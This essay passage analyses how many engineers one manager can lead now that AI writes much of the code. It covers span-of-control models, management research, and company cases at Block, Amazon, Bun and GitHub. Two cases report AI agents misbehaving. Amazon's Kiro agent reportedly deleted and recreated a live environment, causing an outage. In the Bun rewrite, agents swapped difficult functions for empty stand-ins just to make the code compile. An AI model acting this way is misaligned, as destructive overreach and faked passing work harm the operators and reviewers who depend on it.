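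None of these studies compares teams whose managers have different numbers of reports. He and colleagues divided their developers by seniority, the age of the code and their use of AI, and DX divided its customers by size, industry and region. Many of the GitHub developers work on public projects where they have no manager. Meta therefore cannot use the results to judge whether 20 people per manager is better than 50, even in teams where AI writes nearly everything.

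The studies do suggest that Meta's September request has a drawback if careful review is scarce, because the experienced engineers a company would choose as managers are probably also among its best reviewers. If Applied AI needs close to 195 more managers, as the 20-person limit implies, it would have up to 195 fewer people to check work full-time. The loss would be smaller if the new managers kept reviewing code, but they would then have less time for the people they manage.

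## Research on how many people one manager can lead

Economists mostly treat a manager's time as the limit on how many people they can lead. A manager can lead fewer people when those people need help more often or each request takes longer. Other researchers have measured how much a good boss adds to a team's output, or asked employees in teams of different sizes how they feel about their work. None of them has studied a division quite like Applied AI, with up to 50 people per manager, but their results help judge whether 50 was likely to work.

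### A formula for the span of control

The best-known model is the "knowledge hierarchy," which the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Workers solve the problems they can and pass harder ones up to someone who knows more. This keeps routine questions away from the experts, and the company doesn't have to teach everyone everything.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version with two layers. Each worker takes on one problem at a time and solves a share q of them alone. Each request for help takes up a share h of the manager's time, whether or not the manager knows the answer. A team of n workers therefore uses h × n × (1 − q) of the manager's time, and the largest team one manager can serve is

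n = 1 / (h(1 − q))

Suppose each worker takes on one problem a week, workers solve half of their problems, and a manager with a 40-hour week spends eight hours on each problem they can't solve. Ten workers then send up five problems a week, which fill the manager's time. If AI helps workers solve 90% of their problems, one manager can serve 50 workers, because 50 workers would also send up five problems a week.

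But AI can also give each worker more problems. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose to 3.2 times their earlier number. If problems grew by the same factor, those 50 workers would bring their manager 16 problems a week. Handling them would take 128 hours, so one manager could support only about 16 people.

| Share of problems solved alone | Problems per worker per week | Largest team |
|---|---|---|
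| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 50 |
| 80% | 1 | 25 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 16 |
| 97% | 3.2 | 52 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive a very wide span is to the assumptions behind it. A company that expects AI to raise the share of questions that don't reach the manager to 90%, but gets 80%, needs twice as many managers as it planned for. AI may also change how long each question takes. If it handles the easy questions, the ones that still reach the manager are harder, and if each takes twice as long, the manager can lead 25 people instead of 50. AI could also reduce the time by drafting answers for the manager to correct.

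The figure of 16 is probably too low for Meta, since most code changes don't raise a question that only a manager can answer. An engineer with a technical problem can ask a senior colleague who has no authority over her. The formula therefore describes expert help and work review at least as well as people management. A company could sensibly have one expert for every ten engineers and one manager for every 50.

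The formula also leaves out coaching, performance ratings and morale, including the chance that people burn out or resign because their manager is busy. Coaching and rating each person takes time, however few questions that person asks. If it takes an hour a week per person, the largest team in the example falls from ten to eight without AI, and from 50 to 22 with it. Even if AI answered every question, coaching and ratings would fill the manager's hours at 40 people.

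### When AI widens spans and when it narrows them

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a limit on how many people one manager can lead, known as the manager's span. Each person on a team takes some of the manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of that time, but a minimum remains, which Farach calls a floor. As AI improves, the span grows toward 1 divided by the floor but never passes it. Earlier models had no floor, so easier communication could widen spans without limit.

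A manager who works 40 hours a week can lead 50 people only if each of them needs 48 minutes or less of the manager's time per week. With 20 people, the limit is two hours each.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, is thinking of a minimum set by important decisions that a team can't easily try out first. A newspaper editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story, even if AI drafts all the routine ones. Software teams may have fewer such decisions than newspapers, because an engineer with AI agents can build two versions of a feature and compare them instead of asking which to build. Coaching and ratings would limit the number of people per manager in the same way for as long as people do them. Farach assumed these minimums and did not measure them, so the paper doesn't show whether Meta's own limit is closer to 20 or 50.

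Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) present another model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. They find that as generative AI improves, the best number of people per manager first falls and only later rises. Their reasoning starts from the fact that AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so someone who knows the subject must check its output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers and ten experts, and AI takes over 40% of the routine work. The company now needs only 60 workers, but the hard problems still come up as often as before and still need ten experts, so the span falls from ten to six. Later, as the AI gets better, the company hires more knowledgeable workers, who can check the AI themselves and send fewer problems up. It may then need only three experts for the 60 workers, a span of 20. (The numbers are again only illustrative.)

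The span also narrows at first if AI assists workers instead of replacing them, but in this case it narrows because the company can hire people who know less and ask for help more often. Xu and colleagues get the same pattern when the company uses AI to replace or assist its experts.

They conclude that flattening a hierarchy in advance is counterproductive, because it creates bottlenecks in quality control and in handling unusual problems just when expert oversight matters more. This resembles Meta in the spring of 2026. But their "span" is the number of workers per expert, and a company can remove managers without losing experts if the managers go back to engineering. The warning applies better to Meta's layoffs and transfers, which took experienced engineers away from the systems they knew. The model also can't show how far along the curve a company is, so 50:1 could still suit the AI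 of a few years from now.

Ide and Talamàs find that AI's effect on an expert's span depends on how much the AI knows compared with the people it joins. They call AI "basic" if it knows about as much as the workers did before it arrived. When AI is basic, the best experts switch from helping people to helping AI agents. If the agents know less than those people did, they need more help, and the expert's span shrinks. With h at 0.2, an expert could serve 25 people who each solved 80% of their problems alone, but only ten agents that each solve half. Weaker experts' spans grow, because newly promoted colleagues take over the workers who need the most help, and the weaker experts are left with more capable ones.

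"Advanced" AI has about as much knowledge as the experts had. It can answer the least knowledgeable workers' questions itself, which leaves the remaining human experts with more capable teams, and all of those experts end up leading more people.

Ide and Talamàs count both people and AI agents in a manager's span. In their model, an engineer at Meta who directs ten agents has a span of ten, even with no direct reports. Their result on advanced AI is therefore weak support for giving a manager 50 human reports, since much of the wider span could be software, which doesn't need ratings or career advice.

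*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives conditions under which AI reduces the number of management layers. If a company removes a layer but keeps the same number of workers, the average number of people each manager leads has to rise. For 1,000 workers, going from three layers of managers to two raises that average from ten to about 32.

Giving each manager more reports doesn't always reduce the number of management layers. If every manager in Applied AI, a division of 6,500 people, had 50 reports, the division would need 130 first-line managers, three people above them and one at the top. With 20 reports each, it would need 325, then 17, then one. Both structures have three layers. Zuckerberg's main argument for flattening in 2023 was that each layer slows decisions, which isn't a reason to prefer 50 reports to the later limit of about 20. It would be a reason to avoid ten reports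 per manager, which would require a fourth layer.

### Evidence from companies that became flatter

Large American companies were becoming flatter long before generative AI. The standard study, by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006), used a consulting firm's surveys of about 300 companies from 1986 to 1999. They found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, with fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. But the surveys covered only the top of each company, where the direct reports are senior executives, so they provide little evidence about a first-line manager with 50 engineers.

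In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online resumes to work out the layers of more than 3,100 US public companies from 2016 to 2023. They ranked jobs by how people moved between them inside a company. If many people go from job A to job B and few go back, B probably ranks higher. If people move both ways about equally often, the jobs are probably in the same layer. By this measure, the average company has ten layers.

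Companies reduced their management layers after they adopted AI. Farach cites a similar result by Babina and colleagues (2023), who found that companies investing in AI ended up with a smaller share of middle and senior employees. Both results fit the idea that AI reduces the need for managers, but neither shows how many people each remaining manager led. A company can also lose a layer by shrinking, and data that end in 2023 provide almost no evidence about the coding agents Meta based its plans on.

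It is also unclear whether flatter companies do better. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers of management had higher profit margins and returns on assets and steadier share prices, but also higher overhead costs and less revenue per employee. The higher profits may only mean that profitable companies can afford more managers. In another version of the paper, Ewens and Giroud report that flatter companies coped better with COVID-19. This suggests that flatter companies could adapt faster, which is roughly the advantage Meta was hoping for.

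*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that US companies hired fewer managers per non-manager after adopting office software for organizing shared work. The evidence suggests that the software reduced how much supervision people needed, rather than letting each manager supervise more people. In Garicano's terms, it raised q more than it lowered h.

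Meta's AI-generated performance reports were meant to help a manager keep track of a large group. They save the manager time but don't make engineers any less likely to need help. If AI works like the earlier tools, Meta would gain more from AI that answers engineers' questions than from AI that summarizes their performance for their manager.

### What a good boss adds to output

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) comes closest to measuring what people lose when they share a boss with more colleagues. It uses daily records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large, unnamed service company from June 2006 to May 2010. The workers dealt with customers, and a computer timed each transaction. Teams averaged nine people. Workers changed bosses several times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

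Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a team's output by about as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. Workers with better bosses were also more likely to stay. About a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained a year after the worker stopped working for that boss.

The economists also estimated how a boss's effect on each worker changes with team size. They divided the effect by N^θ, where N is the number of people in the team. If θ is 0, the boss is like a lecturer, who can teach 50 people as well as nine, while a θ of 1 makes the boss more like a private tutor, who has less time for each pupil as others join. They estimated θ at 0.3, which implies that a worker in a team of 50 gets about 60% of the benefit that a worker in a team of nine gets.

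The average boss added about 18 transactions an hour to a team of nine, or two per worker. The table extends this to larger teams.

| People per boss | Extra transactions per worker per hour | Bosses for 100 workers | Total extra transactions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 11 | 200 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5 | 157 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 2 | 120 |

Cutting the number of people per boss from 50 to 20 takes three more bosses and adds about 37 transactions an hour, or about 12 for each new boss. An average worker handles about ten, so the three are slightly more useful as bosses. Cutting the number from 20 to nine takes six more bosses, who add only about seven transactions each and would be more useful as workers. A limit of about 20 therefore looks sensible.

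The calculation is too rough to settle the matter, however. Teams of 50 are far larger than typical teams in the data. The figure of 18 depends on the assumption that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th. Bosses at the company also earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, so even the change from 50 to 20 may not pay for itself. On the other hand, hourly output doesn't include the savings when fewer people quit. The company chose teams of about nine, so either it employed too many bosses or they did useful things that a count of transactions doesn't measure.

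Serving customers is also very different from most software engineering, because the workers hardly depended on each other. It is more similar to writing puzzles for an AI model, where people get individual tasks every week and someone can count the results. The bosses mainly taught and motivated people, and mostly did not hire them or assign their work. Applied AI's unhappy draftees seem to have received less teaching and motivation than other kinds of management.

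The study's most reliable result is that bosses differ greatly, which is a good reason for Meta to ask former managers first, because it can check their records. A company that needs many managers quickly may be tempted to take anyone who agrees, but 20 people could be worse off under a weak manager than 30 under a strong one. In Lazear and colleagues' model, a company gets the most output by giving its better bosses larger teams, so a single limit on team size is a compromise.

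### Start-ups without managers

Many start-ups begin with no managers below the founders. Saerom Lee, a management professor at Wharton, studied start-ups in "The Myth of the Flat Startup." According to Knowledge at Wharton's interview-based summary, *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure*, a flat structure can encourage experiments and creativity early on. Later it can lead to conflict, poor coordination and resignations, and finally to commercial failure. The most successful start-ups that began flat usually added levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees.

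Lee explains that without managers, employees keep exploring ideas, take on projects they can't finish and compete for the best projects. Men, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence when there is no formal authority and take the most promising projects. In a related field experiment with 8,000 job candidates, advertising a flat structure reduced the share of women among applicants by 25%.

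The figure of 20 or 30 is close to Meta's proposed limit, but it refers to the size of a whole company. It still suggests that one founder can't lead many more people than that without help. Lee gives no effect sizes for commercial success in the interview, and the causation could partly run in reverse, since a start-up that sells well hires more people and then needs managers for them.

Applied AI also had a lot of structure that a start-up lacks, including a personnel department, set pay levels and a vice president who decided what the division was for. Its engineers got their tasks from above, so they were unlikely to explore too many ideas. The part of Lee's account about competition for good work probably applies best. When most of the work is dull, people will want the few interesting assignments, and a manager with 50 reports may give them to whoever asks most often.

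### Gallup's figures on team size and engagement

Very large teams are becoming more common, but they are still unusual. The polling company Gallup found that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Harter's *Span of Control* attributes most of the latest increase to teams of 25 or more. The median manager still has five or six reports. Two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten, and 13% have 25 or more.

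A few very large teams pull the average far above the median. If nine managers have six reports each and the tenth has 66, the average is 12. So most managers don't have a team of 12, the size reported in the news as typical.

Gallup studied 92,252 teams in 46 countries. Among teams of up to 19 people, the more engaged ones were more productive and had lower turnover. For teams of 20 or more, this link was clear in some industries, such as healthcare and transportation, but inconsistent in others. Harter concludes that teams of 12 or more can do well when they are well managed, and that small teams struggle when they are poorly managed.

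Feedback seemed to matter most. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with about 25% of the others. The pattern held regardless of team size.

That result compares people who got good feedback in large teams with people who got it in small ones, so it doesn't show that team size is unimportant. A manager of 50 will find it much harder to give everyone good feedback. Gallup recommends a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each person every week. Managers typically spend 40% of their time on their own hands-on work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Fifteen-minute conversations with 50 people would take 12.5 hours, about half of that time.

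The gap between 70% and 25% probably also overstates the effect of feedback. The same employees answered both questions, and people who like their jobs may be more generous about what their boss tells them. Gallup also sells tools for selecting and training managers, so it has a commercial interest in the view that managers' talent matters more than the number of people they manage. But the study of service workers, which used data on their actual output, supports that view to some extent.

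Hands-on work is a particular risk at Meta because the company has told its managers to write code. Managers who spent more than 40% of their time on hands-on work were less engaged, especially if they had larger teams. Those who spent less than 40% were more engaged than average, regardless of team size. A manager with 20 reports and little coding to do might therefore cope better than one with 12 reports who does a full share of the team's programming.

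Some of the people Meta asked may have had reasons to hesitate. Gallup reported that only 22% of managers worldwide were engaged at work in 2025, down nine percentage points from 2022, the steepest fall for any group of workers. Harter also mentions more burnout and job-hunting among managers.

### The arguments for and against 50:1

When Meta's plan for Applied AI became public in March 2026, André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior and the executive dean of Bayes Business School in London, predicted that "it's going to end in tragedy." But he also told Zillman that an engineering division was a reasonable place to try it, because flat structures work best among experts. Software engineers coordinate with each other, follow professional norms, and can often judge a colleague's code better than a manager can. Spicer put academics like himself in the same category.

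He still expected managers to get swamped and burn out, and junior and less experienced employees to be overlooked. He also expected many people in between to lack direction, while the loudest employees and the most difficult cases took up the manager's limited attention.

This is more useful than the prediction of tragedy because Meta could check for each problem. For example, it could compare how often junior and senior engineers on the same team spoke to their manager, or count how many managers of large teams asked to step down. The complaints the press reported in June best match the lack of direction. They are weaker evidence on the other two problems, since the reports include little from managers and don't separate junior staff from senior.

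Spicer's argument about experts also depends on the work they do. Professional norms help engineers build software together, because they largely agree on what good code looks like and have to fit their work to each other's. The engineers drafted into Applied AI were experienced, but many were new to writing problems for AI models and did it alone, so they had less of the peer coordination that normally makes up for a distant manager. An established engineering team with 50 people per manager might have coped much better.

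According to Spicer, large flat teams usually split into smaller groups and form makeshift hierarchies. He cites research that puts the right size at seven people per manager, give or take a few. The pods elsewhere at Meta were a planned version of such groups. Like a pod lead, an informal leader can't rate anyone, and colleagues can't easily object if they think the wrong person has taken charge.

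Spicer thought AI might ease some of these strains by assigning tasks and counseling employees. He was less sure that flattening would last. When companies computerized their offices in the 1980s and 1990s, they removed many middle managers but later hired even more. He said this was because companies became more complex and had more groups of people to satisfy, not because the computers had failed. AI agents could likewise do everything Meta hoped for, and Meta could still need more managers if it uses the agents to take on more products and projects.

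## What happened at other companies

Several other companies also cut back on managers, but the reports on them describe nothing like Meta's September request that AI staff become managers again. That may be partly because most of the reports date from the first half of 2026, too early for a reversal. Meta had also raised its number of people per manager much further than the others seem to have, so it had more to undo.

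These cases are a skewed sample. Companies write up the AI projects that went well, which often used tools the companies sell, while employees are more likely to leak the ones that went badly. None of the companies kept a comparable group of teams under the old arrangements, so even a clear success or failure could have had another cause.

### Block's player-coaches

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, cut about 40% of its staff in February 2026. Weeks later its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted the end of middle management, as Munis (2026) reported for Fortune. Dorsey wrote the prediction with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board, so neither is a neutral judge of the plan.

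In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha start from the idea that a hierarchy is mainly a way to move information. They write that one leader can handle three to eight people, so a large organization needs many layers, and each layer slows the information passing through it. Block's staff work remotely and leave written records of their decisions, code and plans. AI can turn these records into a constantly updated picture of the company, which the essay calls a "world model." An engineer could then ask the system whether the lending team has finished a change, instead of asking her manager to ask the lending team's manager.

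Block's plan has three roles:

- *Individual contributors* build and run the company's systems.
- *Directly responsible individuals* own a problem, such as why a certain group of merchants keeps leaving, for perhaps 90 days. They can draw on people from several teams.
- *Player-coaches* write code or design products themselves and also help the people around them develop.

At Block, a player-coach looks after people while somebody else sets the priorities. Meta's pod leads had nearly the opposite job, running the daily work with no say over careers. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who decides ratings and pay at Block.

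Their argument works best for status meetings and progress reports, which software could plausibly replace. It is weaker for coaching, and they more or less concede this by giving that job to player-coaches. Block has therefore dropped the title of manager but kept much of a manager's work. Combining coaching with hands-on work may also be hard to sustain, since Gallup found that managers with a lot of hands-on work are less engaged.

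Dorsey's plan is less extreme than it sounds. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, a weak source, he wants two or three layers of management between himself and any employee, down from five. With roughly 6,000 people left at Block, two layers would mean about 18 reports per manager, and three would mean about nine. Both figures are within Meta's later limit of about 20 and far below the 50 per manager that Applied AI started with.

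The early results are mostly about Block's share price, which rose more than 20% after the layoffs and about 3% after the essay, according to Particle.news' *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha Detail AI Plan to Replace Middle Managers*. Investors may simply have liked the smaller payroll. Dorsey and Botha said the change was at an early stage and expected parts of it to break.

These accounts are all too early to show how the structure was working by December 2026. Good financial results would not show whether it worked either, because Block lost two-fifths of its staff at about the same time as it changed roles. More useful evidence would be the number of people per player-coach, how many of those people resigned, and how much of the week player-coaches spent on their own code.

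Fortune reported in May that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had also replaced managers with player-coaches while laying off 14% of its staff. This shows that the idea was popular but doesn't show whether it worked.

Companies had tried to do without managers before current AI. The online shoe retailer Zappos adopted Holacracy, a system that eliminates management titles, and lost a significant number of employees, as Dorsey and Botha acknowledge. Dorsey and Botha think such experiments failed because companies had no other good way to pass information around without managers. But if people left Zappos because nobody was looking after their careers or settling their disputes, better information flow would not have kept them.

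### Amazon's outage and its new review rule

Amazon began with a fairly modest target in September 2024, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each major part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. A unit with ten individual contributors per manager would have to reach 11.5, which means losing about one manager in eight. Going from ten to 50 would mean losing about four in five.

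Amazon's best-known problem with AI tools occurred in December 2025 at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage of one system in mainland China. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* says the agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

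On 20 February 2026, Amazon published what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal. The company blamed the interruption on an employee who had set up access controls wrongly, not on the AI. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in only one region. Amazon wrote that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon is probably right about the scale of the event. A tool for looking at bills matters much less than the servers that run customers' websites, and headlines about an "AWS outage" suggest something bigger. But Amazon also called the event "brief," which understates its length if it lasted 13 hours.

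The two accounts of the cause are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Briefly reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, adds that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. So an employee made a mistake with the permissions, and the agent then used them to delete a whole environment. Amazon is right that an engineer using any other tool could have had the same excessive access, but most engineers would have hesitated before deleting the environment.

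Amazon's statements about a possible second outage are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times reported an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an AWS spokesperson said the company had added safeguards "following these events." In a later statement published in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." The plural "events" may have been careless wording, or a second event may have affected some other part of Amazon, which the denial does not rule out.

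Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer now has to check before a colleague, or an agent with that colleague's permissions, can work on the live systems that customers use. The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error. That objection seems weak, since review by a second person is a standard remedy for human mistakes. The rule does suggest that Amazon no longer trusted one engineer with an agent to change live systems alone.

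The rule adds work review and limits what agents can do, but it doesn't require more managers. The reports don't connect the outage to Amazon's cut in managers, and a manager with a smaller team might not have noticed the wrong permissions. Pressure to use the tools may have mattered more. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

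### Two large rewrites led by single engineers

The best evidence for light supervision comes from two projects in which AI agents translated large programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The programs were Bun, which developers use to run and test JavaScript code, and the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
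| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days until all tests passed | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and discloses that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

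Sumner could not have read everything. The change added about a million lines, so at 12 hours a day he would have had to read nearly 130 lines a minute. He read many parts next to the original code, and otherwise checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real problems.

Sumner also stepped in when the agents went wrong. Some used commands that interfered with each other's work. Others, told to make the code compile, replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He mostly changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand, so that they wouldn't repeat their mistakes. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and an engineer who knew it less well might have missed the stand-ins.

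Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went to getting it to compile and pass the tests, so even here checking and fixing took much longer than writing.

The work continued after the 11 days. When Sumner published his account eight weeks later, the new version was available for testing but was not yet an official release. The team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. One regression involved a check in the old code that also carried out a necessary step. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version that users get, so the step was lost there, although everything worked in the debugging version.

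Nineteen regressions is few for a program of this size, though the count includes only those someone had noticed. There is also good evidence that the new version works in practice. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found traces of it in his own copy. Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed the switch.

GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the achievement of "just one engineer and a team of agents." Toub (2026), who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. But Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. The estimate of Toub's own time, about three weeks, therefore understates the human effort, and nobody seems to have published the teammates' hours.

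The team replaced one component in each of 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That averages more than 6,000 lines per pull request, about 100 times the median at the company that He and colleagues studied. Jovanović notes that no human read all of the code. Doing so would take one person 40 working weeks at 500 lines an hour, which is a guess at how fast a reviewer can read carefully.

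Both accounts come from people whose employers sell the AI they used. The engineers themselves estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody can check their estimates. Even if the estimates are double the true figures, the savings are very large.

### Whether this would work for new products

In both projects, the engineers could check the new program against the old one, for instance by giving both the same file and comparing the results. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes the existing application as a specification for the agents.

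Bun's tests, which made more than a million individual checks, were another advantage. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Willison calls this a crucial enabling factor. Sumner also kept the design almost the same, so anyone who knew the old code could compare the two versions side by side. GitHub's piecemeal method made faults easier to locate, because a fault that appeared after a component changed was probably in that component. The team shipped 135 releases during the work, so users were trying out the new parts throughout.

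A new product has no earlier version to compare it with. If a team builds an app for splitting restaurant bills, tests can show that the shares add up to the total, but not whether people want to divide the wine separately or would use the app. Engineer's Codex makes a similar point about how an interface should feel and whether a feature needs to exist. Even in a rewrite, the old program is an imperfect guide, since agents can miss behavior that nobody wrote down or tested.

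Small teams can still build new software with agents. Engineers at OpenAI reported that a team of three, later seven, had used the company's coding agent, Codex, to produce about a million lines of code in five months for a new internal product that hundreds of colleagues used. This is a counterexample to the idea that light supervision works only for rewrites, but colleagues are forgiving users who can easily tell the engineers what is wrong. A payment service for the public would need more checking before release.

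The lesson from Bun and GitHub applies best at Meta to replacing old internal systems, where engineers can compare the new system's results with the old one's. It applies only partly to Applied AI, where people also have to judge whether a puzzle is worth using.

The rewrites are also weak evidence of how many people a manager can lead. They needed few managers because they needed few people. If one engineer using AI does the work of three people, a manager has two fewer people to coach and rate. Applied AI, by contrast, still had thousands of people to manage.
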